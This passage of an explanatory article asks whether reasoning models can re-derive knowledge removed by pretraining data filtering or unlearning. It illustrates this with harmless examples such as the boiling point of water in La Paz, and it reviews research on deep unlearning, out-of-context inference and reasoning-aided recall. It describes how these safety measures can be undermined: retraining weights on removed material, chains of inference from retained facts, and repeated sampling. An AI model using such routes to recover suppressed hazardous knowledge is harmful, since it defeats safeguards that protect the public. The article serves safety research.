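# Can reasoning models work out knowledge that was filtered from their training data?

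## What data filtering removes and what reasoning models do

Pretraining data filtering is a safety measure for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before training a model, the developer removes documents on a hazardous subject, such as biological weapons, from the training text. The filtered model should then lack knowledge of that subject, so even a user who gets past its refusals should learn little of use.

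A reasoning model is a language model given extra training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. These models now solve hard problems in mathematics and science. Hazardous knowledge rests partly on ordinary science, which developers want to keep in the training data, so a model that reasons well enough might work out the filtered facts from what remains.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model that knows nothing about cooking at high altitude. The developer would filter out facts such as this one: in La Paz, Bolivia, about 3,600 metres above sea level, water boils at roughly 88 °C instead of 100 °C, so potatoes take longer to soften.

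### How facts get into a model, and how a filter keeps them out

A language model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text (billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the real next word more likely. Many of these small adjustments together enable the model to complete "in La Paz water boils at", without anyone entering the fact directly.

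In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and added passages about invented things to the training text. One passage described a "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars, which cannot have appeared in the model's earlier training. Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability it gave to the right words rose almost at once, then fell as training moved on to other text. Gains were largest for sentences the model had seen word for word, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for statements that combined several sentences of the passage.

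So a model retains a fact when it encounters the fact often enough to offset forgetting. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when small models with 360 million weights were trained on invented facts, accuracy climbed steeply over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000. A model that size would probably learn little from one remark about kettles in La Paz, but a lot from a few hundred. Larger models may need fewer exposures, since Chang and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion weights gained more from each encounter than one with 1 billion.

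A filter is meant to bring the number of encounters close to zero. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built one that works in stages, starting with a keyword list. For the cooking case, the list might include "boiling point", "pressure cooker" and "high-altitude baking". Their list had about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post also titled *Deep Ignorance* by EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the work. Documents with fewer than two listed terms, roughly nine in ten, passed without further inspection.

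Documents that the keyword list catches go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to distinguish the target subject from harmless related ones. It should keep a chemistry lecture on vapour pressure, even though the lecture mentions boiling points many times, and flag a recipe column for Andean cooks. The developer discards every document that scores above a chosen threshold, and may replace the discarded text with documents that the keyword list caught but the classifier scored below the threshold, which keeps the share of scientific text roughly constant. A stricter developer can skip the classifier and discard everything the keywords catch. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of their pretraining documents this way. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, settled on a classifier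 alone and adjusted its strictness by moving the threshold.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. A mountaineer's memoir, for example, may give the boiling point of water in La Paz only once in 300 pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead filter individual tokens (words or pieces of words). In one variant, the model still reads the unwanted tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaces them. The researchers chose to filter tokens partly because GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had unexpectedly learned some basic French from phrases scattered through its English training documents.

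### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from the opposite end: the model has already learned the fact, and the developer trains it further to remove or suppress it. This takes two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject (recipes for La Paz) and the retain set covers what should survive (everything else, or a sample of it). Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the general aim as choosing the weights θ that minimise

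ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

where ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set D_f, ℓ_r is low when it still behaves as before on the retain set D_r, and γ sets the balance between the two.

A widely used method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that its internal activity at one layer is pushed towards a random pattern when it processes forget-set text and stays as it was when it processes retain-set text. After this training, a question about boiling potatoes in La Paz produces internal activity close to noise.

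It is much less clear whether unlearning removes the fact itself, so filtered and unlearned models provide different kinds of evidence. If the filter worked, a filtered model never learned the 88 °C figure, so a correct answer cannot be left over from earlier learning. When an unlearned model answers correctly, the first explanation to suspect is that some of the original knowledge remains.

### How developers make reasoning models

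Developers usually train a reasoning model by applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to a pretrained model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The rewards are "verifiable" because a program can check the answer without a human judge. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

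*DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually full account of the procedure. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. Training then compares each attempt's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

and changes the weights so that attempts with a positive A become likelier and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the question is a physics exercise on the boiling point of alcohol under reduced pressure, and 4 of the 16 attempts reach the number in the key. Counting only the reward for correctness, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets roughly +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

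The reward for a correct answer does not depend on the steps that led to it, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes. Even so, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the first model from this process, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. During training, its reasoning traces (the text of the intermediate steps) grew steadily longer, and it began rechecking its work and trying alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of either.

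If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes this kind of training as the dominant way to make large reasoning models, notes that the shortage of rewards is worst where a model has had no exposure to the domain. The training can improve how a model uses what it partly knows, but it is a poor way to teach a missing fact unless the answer key contains that fact.

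### Spending more computation on a question

Developers and users can also improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer, without changing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent progress to this and to training after pretraining.

The simplest way is a longer trace. A model working on the La Paz question might correct an earlier step that used the air pressure at sea level, but it might also change a right answer to a wrong one. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. If a model is initially right a fraction p of the time, corrects a fraction r of its wrong answers and changes a fraction d of its right answers to wrong ones, revision changes its accuracy by (1 − p)r − pd. For example, a model that is initially right 80% of the time,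 corrects a quarter of its wrong answers and changes a tenth of its right ones to wrong loses 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times. Its answers vary because it picks its words partly at random. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) cites earlier work in which, on hard problems, the chance that at least one of many attempts was right exceeded the chance for a single attempt by more than 50 percentage points. But a user needs one answer, so a person or a program has to choose among the attempts. Yang and colleagues express the rate of correct final answers as the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance of picking a right answer when there is one.

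Voting is the standard way to choose among attempts, and means taking the most common final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) traces this technique, called "self-consistency", to 2023 work by Wang and colleagues. Voting raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. If nine attempts at the La Paz question end on 88 °C and seven scatter between 80 and 95, the vote returns 88. But the vote returns a wrong number if most attempts share the same wrong air pressure. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists this kind of shared error as the method's typical failure.

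Choosing among candidate answers is easier when something outside the model can test them. Yang and colleagues gave five low-cost reasoning models 100 programming tasks each, with three candidate programs per task. Running the candidates on a few published examples produced 453 correct submissions out of 500, while letting the same model judge its own candidates produced 376. That gap overstates the advantage of running the examples, because the judging stage often returned no usable choice, and keeping an available candidate in those cases recovers 61 submissions. In mathematics, where they had no such examples to run, judging with that fallback did about as well as voting, with 186 and 182 correct answers out of 292.

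None of these techniques adds facts to the weights. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) describes them as often searching for a correct reasoning path rather than using the model's inherent knowledge.

### Testing for hazardous knowledge

An exam on how to build a weapon would help anyone who read it to build one. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a proxy, testing less sensitive knowledge that tends to accompany the hazardous kind. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry wrote multiple-choice questions, 3,668 in the published version, about material that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the hazardous knowledge. Unlearning researchers still rely on the benchmark. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) takes its forget set, the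 material a model should unlearn, from the WMDP documents and measures success by the fall in WMDP scores.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to combine what it knows. For reasoning models, the inference from a low score is the weaker of the two, because a model could miss a question when it answers immediately but get it right when it can reason first.

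A model can also beat chance on multiple-choice questions without knowing the answers. Random guessing among four options scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore removed the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left a subset of 868. In a second subset of 1,076, which overlaps with the first, they scored each answer separately so that the model never saw the options side by side.

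They also wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and used them in two tests. In the closed-book test, the model gets only the question and must rely on its weights. In the open-book test, the prompt also includes the abstract, so the model only has to read it. For the La Paz question, an open-book prompt would include a page from an Andean cookbook. A correct closed-book answer doesn't show whether the model already had the answer in its weights or worked it out.

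### Four routes to a missing fact

If the filtered model gives the right answer, 88 °C, it could have recalled it. The filter may have missed the memoir or several hundred travel diaries, so that the model learned the number in training. Even a model that first gets the number on its thirtieth try may have remembered it, because models hold rarely seen facts weakly. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), some of these facts surface only when the model samples its answers at random.

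The model could have looked up the number with a search tool or in a document the user supplied. Filtering does little to stop a model from using information it looks up, as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained did well on the open-book questions.

Somebody may also have retrained the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can continue training it on the cookery texts that the filter removed. How well this works depends on the material. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained repeatedly on one sentence often gave answers that were only approximately right, and they scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking. When the training also included restatements, questions and implications of the same fact, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Filtered models resist retraining more than unlearned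 ones, whose suppressed knowledge can come back quickly, as Glarou and Jaggi note in *DETER* (2026).

The remaining route is derivation. The model has never stored the boiling point in La Paz, but it knows from general physics that air pressure at 3,600 metres is about 64% of the pressure at sea level, that turning a mole of water into steam takes about 40,700 joules, and that boiling temperature and pressure obey the Clausius–Clapeyron relation:

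1/T = 1/373 − (8.314 / 40,700) × ln 0.64

This gives T ≈ 361 kelvin, or 88 °C. The calculation uses only material from a physics course, which no filter aimed at cookery would remove. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) raises this as a problem for measuring how models learn, since other facts in the training text may hold enough information to answer a question, or at least to guess well.

The question here is whether reasoning models can take this last route to knowledge that a filter has removed. The answer "88 °C" looks the same whichever route the model took. Even a clear calculation in the trace is weak evidence that the model derived the answer, since a model that already had the number could produce working to fit it. Before crediting a model with a derivation, a tester has to check that the fact was absent from the training text and the prompt, that the model had no search tool, and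 that nobody had since trained it on the cookbooks.

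## Which missing facts can be inferred from what remains

The argument that filtering must eventually fail is that people worked out every hazardous technology without a textbook on it, so a capable enough model that knows general physics, chemistry and biology could do the same. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove the general science too or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would make the model unfit for ordinary work.

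The usual reply is that people learned some of these facts only through long series of experiments, many of which failed, and a model that can only reason cannot repeat those experiments. In the cooking example, a model can calculate the boiling point of water in La Paz from physics, but somebody probably had to boil potatoes there to learn how many extra minutes a local variety takes to soften.

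Each argument holds for only some facts, depending on how the missing fact relates to the knowledge that remains after filtering.

### Determined, constrained and arbitrary facts

A missing fact is *determined* if it follows from what the model still knows. Suppose a filter removes every statement of how long the dwarf planet Ceres takes to go round the Sun, but leaves its average distance from the Sun, which is 2.77 times the Earth's. Kepler's third law relates the period T, in years, to the distance a, in Earth distances:

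T² = a³

This gives T = √(2.77³) ≈ 4.6 years, the figure in astronomical tables.

A fact is *constrained* if the remaining knowledge makes some answers more likely than others but doesn't determine which is correct. For example, if nobody had measured the boiling point of octane, a chain of eight carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, a chemist could estimate it from similar chains. Those with six, seven, nine and ten carbons boil at 69, 98, 151 and 174 °C. The midpoint between the values for seven and nine is about 125 °C, close to the measured 126 °C. But isooctane, which has the same atoms in a branched arrangement, boils at 99 °C. A chemist would expect branching to lower the boiling point, but would have trouble predicting exactly how much.

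An *arbitrary* fact has no useful connection to the facts that remain. For example, the Andromeda Galaxy is number 31 in a catalogue of 110 objects begun by the astronomer Charles Messier. The number can't be worked out from the galaxy's size or distance, so a model that knows only the catalogue's length has a 1 in 110 chance of guessing it.

Whether a fact can be inferred depends on what else the filter removes. If the model still has the other 109 entries of Messier's catalogue, it can find Andromeda's number by elimination. A filter aimed at Ceres, however, would probably remove its distance from the Sun along with its orbital period. A model that still knew that Ceres lies in the main asteroid belt, between about 2.1 and 3.3 times Earth's distance from the Sun, could only narrow the period to between 3 and 6 years.

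### How much information the filter leaves

Information theory puts these cases on one scale. Write f for the missing fact and R for the retained knowledge. The conditional entropy H(f | R) is the uncertainty about f, in bits, that remains for an ideal reasoner who knows R:

H(f | R) = −Σ p(x | R) log₂ p(x | R)

The sum runs over the possible values x of the fact, and p(x | R) is the probability of each value given R. (The textbook definition also averages over the possible values of R, but here R is fixed as whatever the filter left.) If n values are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n. Andromeda's number has an entropy of log₂ 110, or about 6.8 bits, given only the length of the catalogue. If 256 whole-degree values for the boiling point seem equally likely to someone who knows no chemistry, and the relatives narrow these to 8, the entropy falls from 8 bits to 3. The period of Ceres has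 zero entropy given its distance and Kepler's law.

When H(f | R) is zero, removing the documents that state f does not remove the information, because R still implies it. The developer also has to remove some of the premises that imply f. In the La Paz calculation, the easiest premise to remove is the city's altitude, since the others are general physics, but a user can type the altitude into the prompt.

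For arbitrary facts the same mathematics favours the filter. A model produces its reasoning trace from what it knows, the question (counted here as part of R) and some random choices, so the trace contains no new information about f:

H(f | R, trace) = H(f | R)

However long a model reasons about Andromeda's catalogue number, it still has only a 1 in 110 chance of guessing it. To do better, it needs outside information, such as a search result, an experiment or a verifier that rejects wrong guesses. When R constrains a fact, longer reasoning can bring the model closer to the best estimate that R allows, but not beyond it.

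However, entropy doesn't measure how much computation the reasoning takes. The product of two 300-digit prime numbers determines both primes, so their conditional entropy given the product is zero, yet no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical time. The boiling point of isooctane is a less extreme case. Quantum mechanics and statistical physics determine it in principle, so an ideal reasoner could work it out without measurements of isooctane or related compounds. Chemists still measure it because calculating it exactly from those laws is impractical.

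This weakens the argument from history. Even if a fact follows from retained science, a model "capable enough" to derive it may need more computation than anyone has. But a developer can't rely much on that limit when the derivation is short, as it is for La Paz. In practice, whether a model can infer a missing fact depends on how many short derivations lead to it from the retained facts.

### How many other facts have to go

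Researchers who study unlearning have tried to count the ways a removed fact can be inferred from those that remain. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with invented people. A developer makes a model unlearn the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, but the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Under the study's rules for family relationships, the removed fact follows from these two.

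Their definition uses the *deductive closure* of a set of facts, which is everything that can be derived from the set by repeatedly applying a fixed list of rules. A model has *deeply* unlearned a fact if the fact lies outside the deductive closure of the facts the model retains. If the model has lost only the fact itself, the unlearning is *superficial*. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal prevents the target from being deduced, where removing any smaller subset would not be enough. A target may have several such sets. For Wyatt, the developer can remove either the fact that links him to his father or the fact that links his parents to each other.

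The researchers trained four models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details about 100 fictitious people. They wrote 48 rules for the relationships and then tried to remove 55 facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Removing a single fact so thoroughly that it can't be inferred from the rest could require removing more than ten others.

For each attempt to remove a fact, *recall* is the share of a minimal set that the model lost, and *accuracy* is the share of the facts outside that set that it kept. No method reached 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely, did best. On Llama2-7b, it kept 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. It could remove the target fact alone with little damage.

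A method that removes eight of the ten facts in a minimal set has a recall of 0.8, but the target still follows from what is left, by the definition of a minimal set. The damage was also mostly to related knowledge. After gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships.

Strict inference rules miss facts that the remaining evidence supports but does not prove, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, allowed for weaker evidence. For instance, a model that has forgotten who runs a company may still know who signs its executive decisions and attends its board meetings. They questioned a model after unlearning about facts related to the target and kept those it affirmed with enough confidence. A stronger language model then judged whether someone could infer the target from those facts.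 They found that the usual tests overestimate how well unlearning works, and that even related facts the model held with low confidence could undermine it.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, searched for chains of facts that connect the two entities in the target fact, such as Ron and Ginny Weasley in the statement that they are siblings. They discarded chains that do not support the target. They then chose which facts to remove by finding a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining chain. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

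One experiment used Harry Potter facts and two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model, it used the 100 known facts with the most supporting chains. A search of a reference map of the novels found 3,197 valid chains for Qwen and 2,794 for Gemma, or around 30 per fact. The method's own search, which did not use the map, found 2,618 for Qwen and 1,376 for Gemma. A developer who relied on the method's search would have left many chains intact, especially in Gemma.

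The results for gradient ascent show how much breaking the chains harms the model's knowledge of nearby facts and its general reasoning. The support score is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if every chain is broken. The next column gives the share of answers about nearby facts that stayed the same, and the last gives the score on a general reasoning test.

| Model | Facts targeted | Support broken | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning |
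|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 |
| Qwen | target only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen | target and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Qwen | target and all support | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Gemma | none | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| Gemma | target only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma | target and minimum cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |
| Gemma | target and all support | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

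Gemma's perfect support score is misleading, because a model that gets everything wrong has also lost the supporting facts. The minimum cut kept the model from getting everything wrong but left much of the support in place. The approach also weakened as the number of targets grew, with Qwen's average support score across five unlearning methods falling from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

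All three studies measure whether the facts needed for an inference remain in the model. They do not show that the unlearned model would combine those facts on its own when asked a question. They also remove facts one by one, while a filter removes documents on a whole subject. A filter aimed at Harry Potter would remove the Weasley parents along with their children, and so break many chains of inference at once. It would miss the chains that rely on general knowledge, like the one to the boiling point of water in La Paz.

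### Guessing facts that the evidence leaves open

Much of science deals with constrained facts, for which a researcher has several plausible candidates and no proof. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) asked what makes a model good at guessing these facts. Their answer uses an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%.

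A *monofact* is a statement that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of training documents. Kalai and Vempala argued in 2024 that a well-calibrated model must make false statements at roughly this rate or higher. Such a model gives some probability to statements it has never seen, and if nothing distinguishes the true ones, nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. Their argument covers arbitrary facts, such as the year Stephen King's *The Shining* came out, but not facts that follow from rules, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754.

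Uzunoglu and colleagues add a middle band, which they call the frontier, of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible. Each has a probability of being true between α and β. Statements that the data already settles lie on one side of the frontier, and a vast number of arbitrary falsehoods lie on the other. The three bands match determined, constrained and arbitrary facts fairly closely.

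On the frontier a model cannot make discoveries without also making mistakes. The expected number of true statements for each false one lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β), whatever the learning method. If every candidate has a 20% chance of being true, the model will produce about four falsehoods for each discovery. The researchers also derive limits on D, the probability that the model gives to discoveries overall. Leaving out the terms for calibration error and sample size, these are

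α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ D ≤ βμ

where μ is the monofact rate and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier.

Two tasks tested the link between monofacts and discovery. In the first, a model had to name a material's exact formula from its chemical elements, its properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out the elements. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of a public materials database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. A monofact in this task was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. In the second task, the model had to find a single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity in three types of human cell. Two open models were trained on sets of equal size with monofact rates from 0 to 1.

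Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and both models. With 16 attempts per material, gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials at a monofact rate of 0, 22.5% at 0.5 and 27.8% at 1. Higher reasoning effort improved the results at every rate, but it didn't make up for less useful training data, since the models trained on more monofacts still did better.

These percentages depended partly on the crystal description, which came from the answer itself. Without it, they fell to 13.9% at a rate of 0 and 20.6% at a rate of 1. The model also got credit if any of its 16 attempts was right. When the researchers cut the prompt down to the list of elements, the 16 attempts contained nearly 14 different formulas on average, so a user would still have had to choose among them. However, the model got no credit for proposing a different material that also met the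 requirements.

A side experiment gave the result most relevant to filtering. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at materials, and a higher monofact rate in the DNA data no longer helped. Training on DNA did not replace examples from materials science. However, the researchers started from existing models, whose pretraining data presumably included plenty about materials.

### Inference from hints scattered through the training text

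A model can also infer a fact during training. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the evidence is in the training text, not in the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues. They trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When they prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it replied in German.

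In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) applied this to removed knowledge. They further trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and Paris, which the documents called only "City 50337". In one example, it was 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away. The city's identity was a determined fact, in the terms used above, because distances to a few well-chosen cities fix a point on the globe.

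The researchers hid five cities in this way, with about 5,000 training examples for each. When asked afterwards which city a number stood for, the model named the right one 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks gave mixed results. After training on sums of hidden variables, each 0 or 1, GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80%. It could write out simple functions such as x + 14 from inputs and outputs alone, but it struggled with more complicated ones. When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, it identified the pair more often than the baseline did but still performed poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

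To check when the inference happened, Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. This model did worse than the trained models on every task and essentially failed on the cities. This suggests that the trained models had combined the evidence during training, rather than recalling a few distances and working out the answer when asked. But the researchers did not let the model reason step by step about the documents, and a current reasoning model given the same distances might well locate Paris.

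A model can infer a missing fact during training by combining thousands of examples, including many it could never recite. This leaves no reasoning trace, and when a user later asks, the model recalls the conclusion. A tester who searched the training text would not find the fact and might wrongly conclude that the model worked it out while answering. A model that reasons while answering has less material, because it has only the prompt and what it can recall, but it can take many more steps and check them.

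It is uncertain how far models' ability to infer missing facts during training extends to real science. Treutlein and colleagues built training sets full of relevant hints, whereas in ordinary pretraining text any hints are scattered among unrelated documents. They thought 2024 models were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Later experiments have mostly looked at other kinds of inference. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that trained on examples of insecure code and could then report that the code it writes is insecure. The same paper describes another model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act more generally as if it were living in that century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) points to evidence that models absorb more from sources that the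 rest of their training data has shown to be reliable. Inferring a habit, a historical period or the reliability of a source is very different from assembling a technical procedure from scattered clues.

Such clues are hard to filter out because each one looks harmless. A filter that removed every document containing the word "Paris" would have kept every document about City 50337.

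## How reasoning brings back facts the model already stores

Developers train models to reason on problems that take several steps, like the boiling-point calculation for La Paz, but reasoning also helps with one-step questions. For example, the Andean name for freeze-dried potato, chuño, is an arbitrary fact, so a model either learned it in training or didn't. Yet a model that gets this kind of question wrong when it answers immediately may get it right if it reasons first.

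A filtered model that fails a question without reasoning but answers it correctly with reasoning may have stored the fact all along and needed the reasoning to recall it. A tester therefore can't conclude from this result alone that the model derived the answer.

### Reasoning when there is nothing to deduce

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off: Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B. Switching reasoning on or off doesn't change the weights, so both modes have the same stored knowledge. The researchers asked 2,000 closed-book questions. Half came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and half from EntityQuestions, which fills in templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and estimated how often at least one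 of a given number of attempts would be right.

Reasoning improved the results for every model on both sets, and sometimes nearly doubled them. If reasoning only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, direct answering should have caught up as the number of attempts grew. The gap persisted and often widened, so reasoning produced answers that direct attempts almost never did.

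Some SimpleQA-Verified questions might have needed several steps, but about 90% are labelled single-step. Reasoning didn't clearly help more on the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, though this comparison is rough because there were few of them.

### Extra tokens as room for computation

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If finding a fact takes more than that, writing extra tokens before the answer can help, because the model can use the internal results from earlier tokens when it writes later ones. Researchers call this explanation the computational buffer. If it is correct, even meaningless text should help.

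Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original trace. When the model answered from these meaningless traces, its accuracy on a single attempt was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

The model did worse when the researchers wrote "Let me think." only once than when they repeated it, so the length of the text mattered. They ran this test to check whether the model simply works better with reasoning switched on because it had more practice in that mode during training.

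One question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model wrongly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. The model also answered 2018 with the long meaningless trace, but got the year wrong with the single sentence.

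With its own traces, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same two sets of questions, so meaningless text provided most of the benefit of reasoning on a single attempt. Real traces had a clearer advantage on the researchers' overall measure, which gives more weight to results from many attempts, and no length of meaningless text matched them there. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the meaningless text got longer, up to about 2,000 tokens, and then got worse.

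Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a similar effect in DeepSeek V3, which had no reinforcement learning for reasoning. They asked questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put filler, either dots or counting sequences, between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 72%. The filler could have helped with the addition as well as the recall, so this is weaker evidence about recall alone. They also cite earlier work that found no benefit from filler in commercial models, so the ability may be fairly new.

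### Related facts as prompts for memory

Meaningless text doesn't explain the whole benefit, so the content of the traces probably matters too. Gekhman and colleagues found that traces for simple questions tend to list candidate answers and related facts, and rarely contain a derivation. The researchers suggest that these facts make the answer easier to recall, much as thinking about a school might bring back a teacher's name, and call this effect factual priming.

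To test this, the researchers used a language model to extract the facts from each reasoning trace. They removed facts that repeated the question and statements that gave the answer. They then gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the remaining facts, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its own trace with reasoning on. For comparison, they also gave it meaningless sentences of about the same length.

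The facts helped considerably more than the meaningless sentences in both modes. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning trace with a list of facts worked as well as ordinary reasoning and used far less text. The researchers also removed every fact that mentioned the answer, even in passing. With reasoning off, this shorter list helped less than the full one but clearly more than the meaningless sentences.

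In one example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla", but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning off, it still answered correctly when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth. When they instead gave it meaningless text of the same length, it named the seventh king.

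The model writes these facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. They then compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces that contained at least one false fact.

| Question set | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
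| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions might produce both false facts and wrong answers, so traces with false facts could end in wrong answers more often even if the false facts did no harm. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, and those with false facts were still less likely to end in the right answer. But they didn't insert false facts to test their effect, so some other problem in an attempt could have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer.

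Keeping only reasoning traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This is of limited use for getting filtered knowledge out of a model, because anyone who can check the supporting facts with a search engine can often look up the answer too. A later section covers whether longer reasoning makes models invent more answers overall.

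### Stored facts and accessible facts

Both mechanisms assume that a model can store a fact without being able to produce it on request. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activity whether an answer was right. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

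The classifier needs access to a model's internals, which outside researchers lack for most commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only the models' answers. The title's "empty shelves" are facts the model never stored, and its "lost keys" are facts it stored but can't retrieve. The two 2026 studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

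Their test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money. To check whether a model has stored, or *encoded*, this fact, they give it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name. The model does both tasks without reasoning, so that it can't work out the answer from other facts.

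To find out whether the model *knows* the fact, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist and two ask for the band, each in formal and everyday wording. The model answers every question eight times, and its grade on question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)
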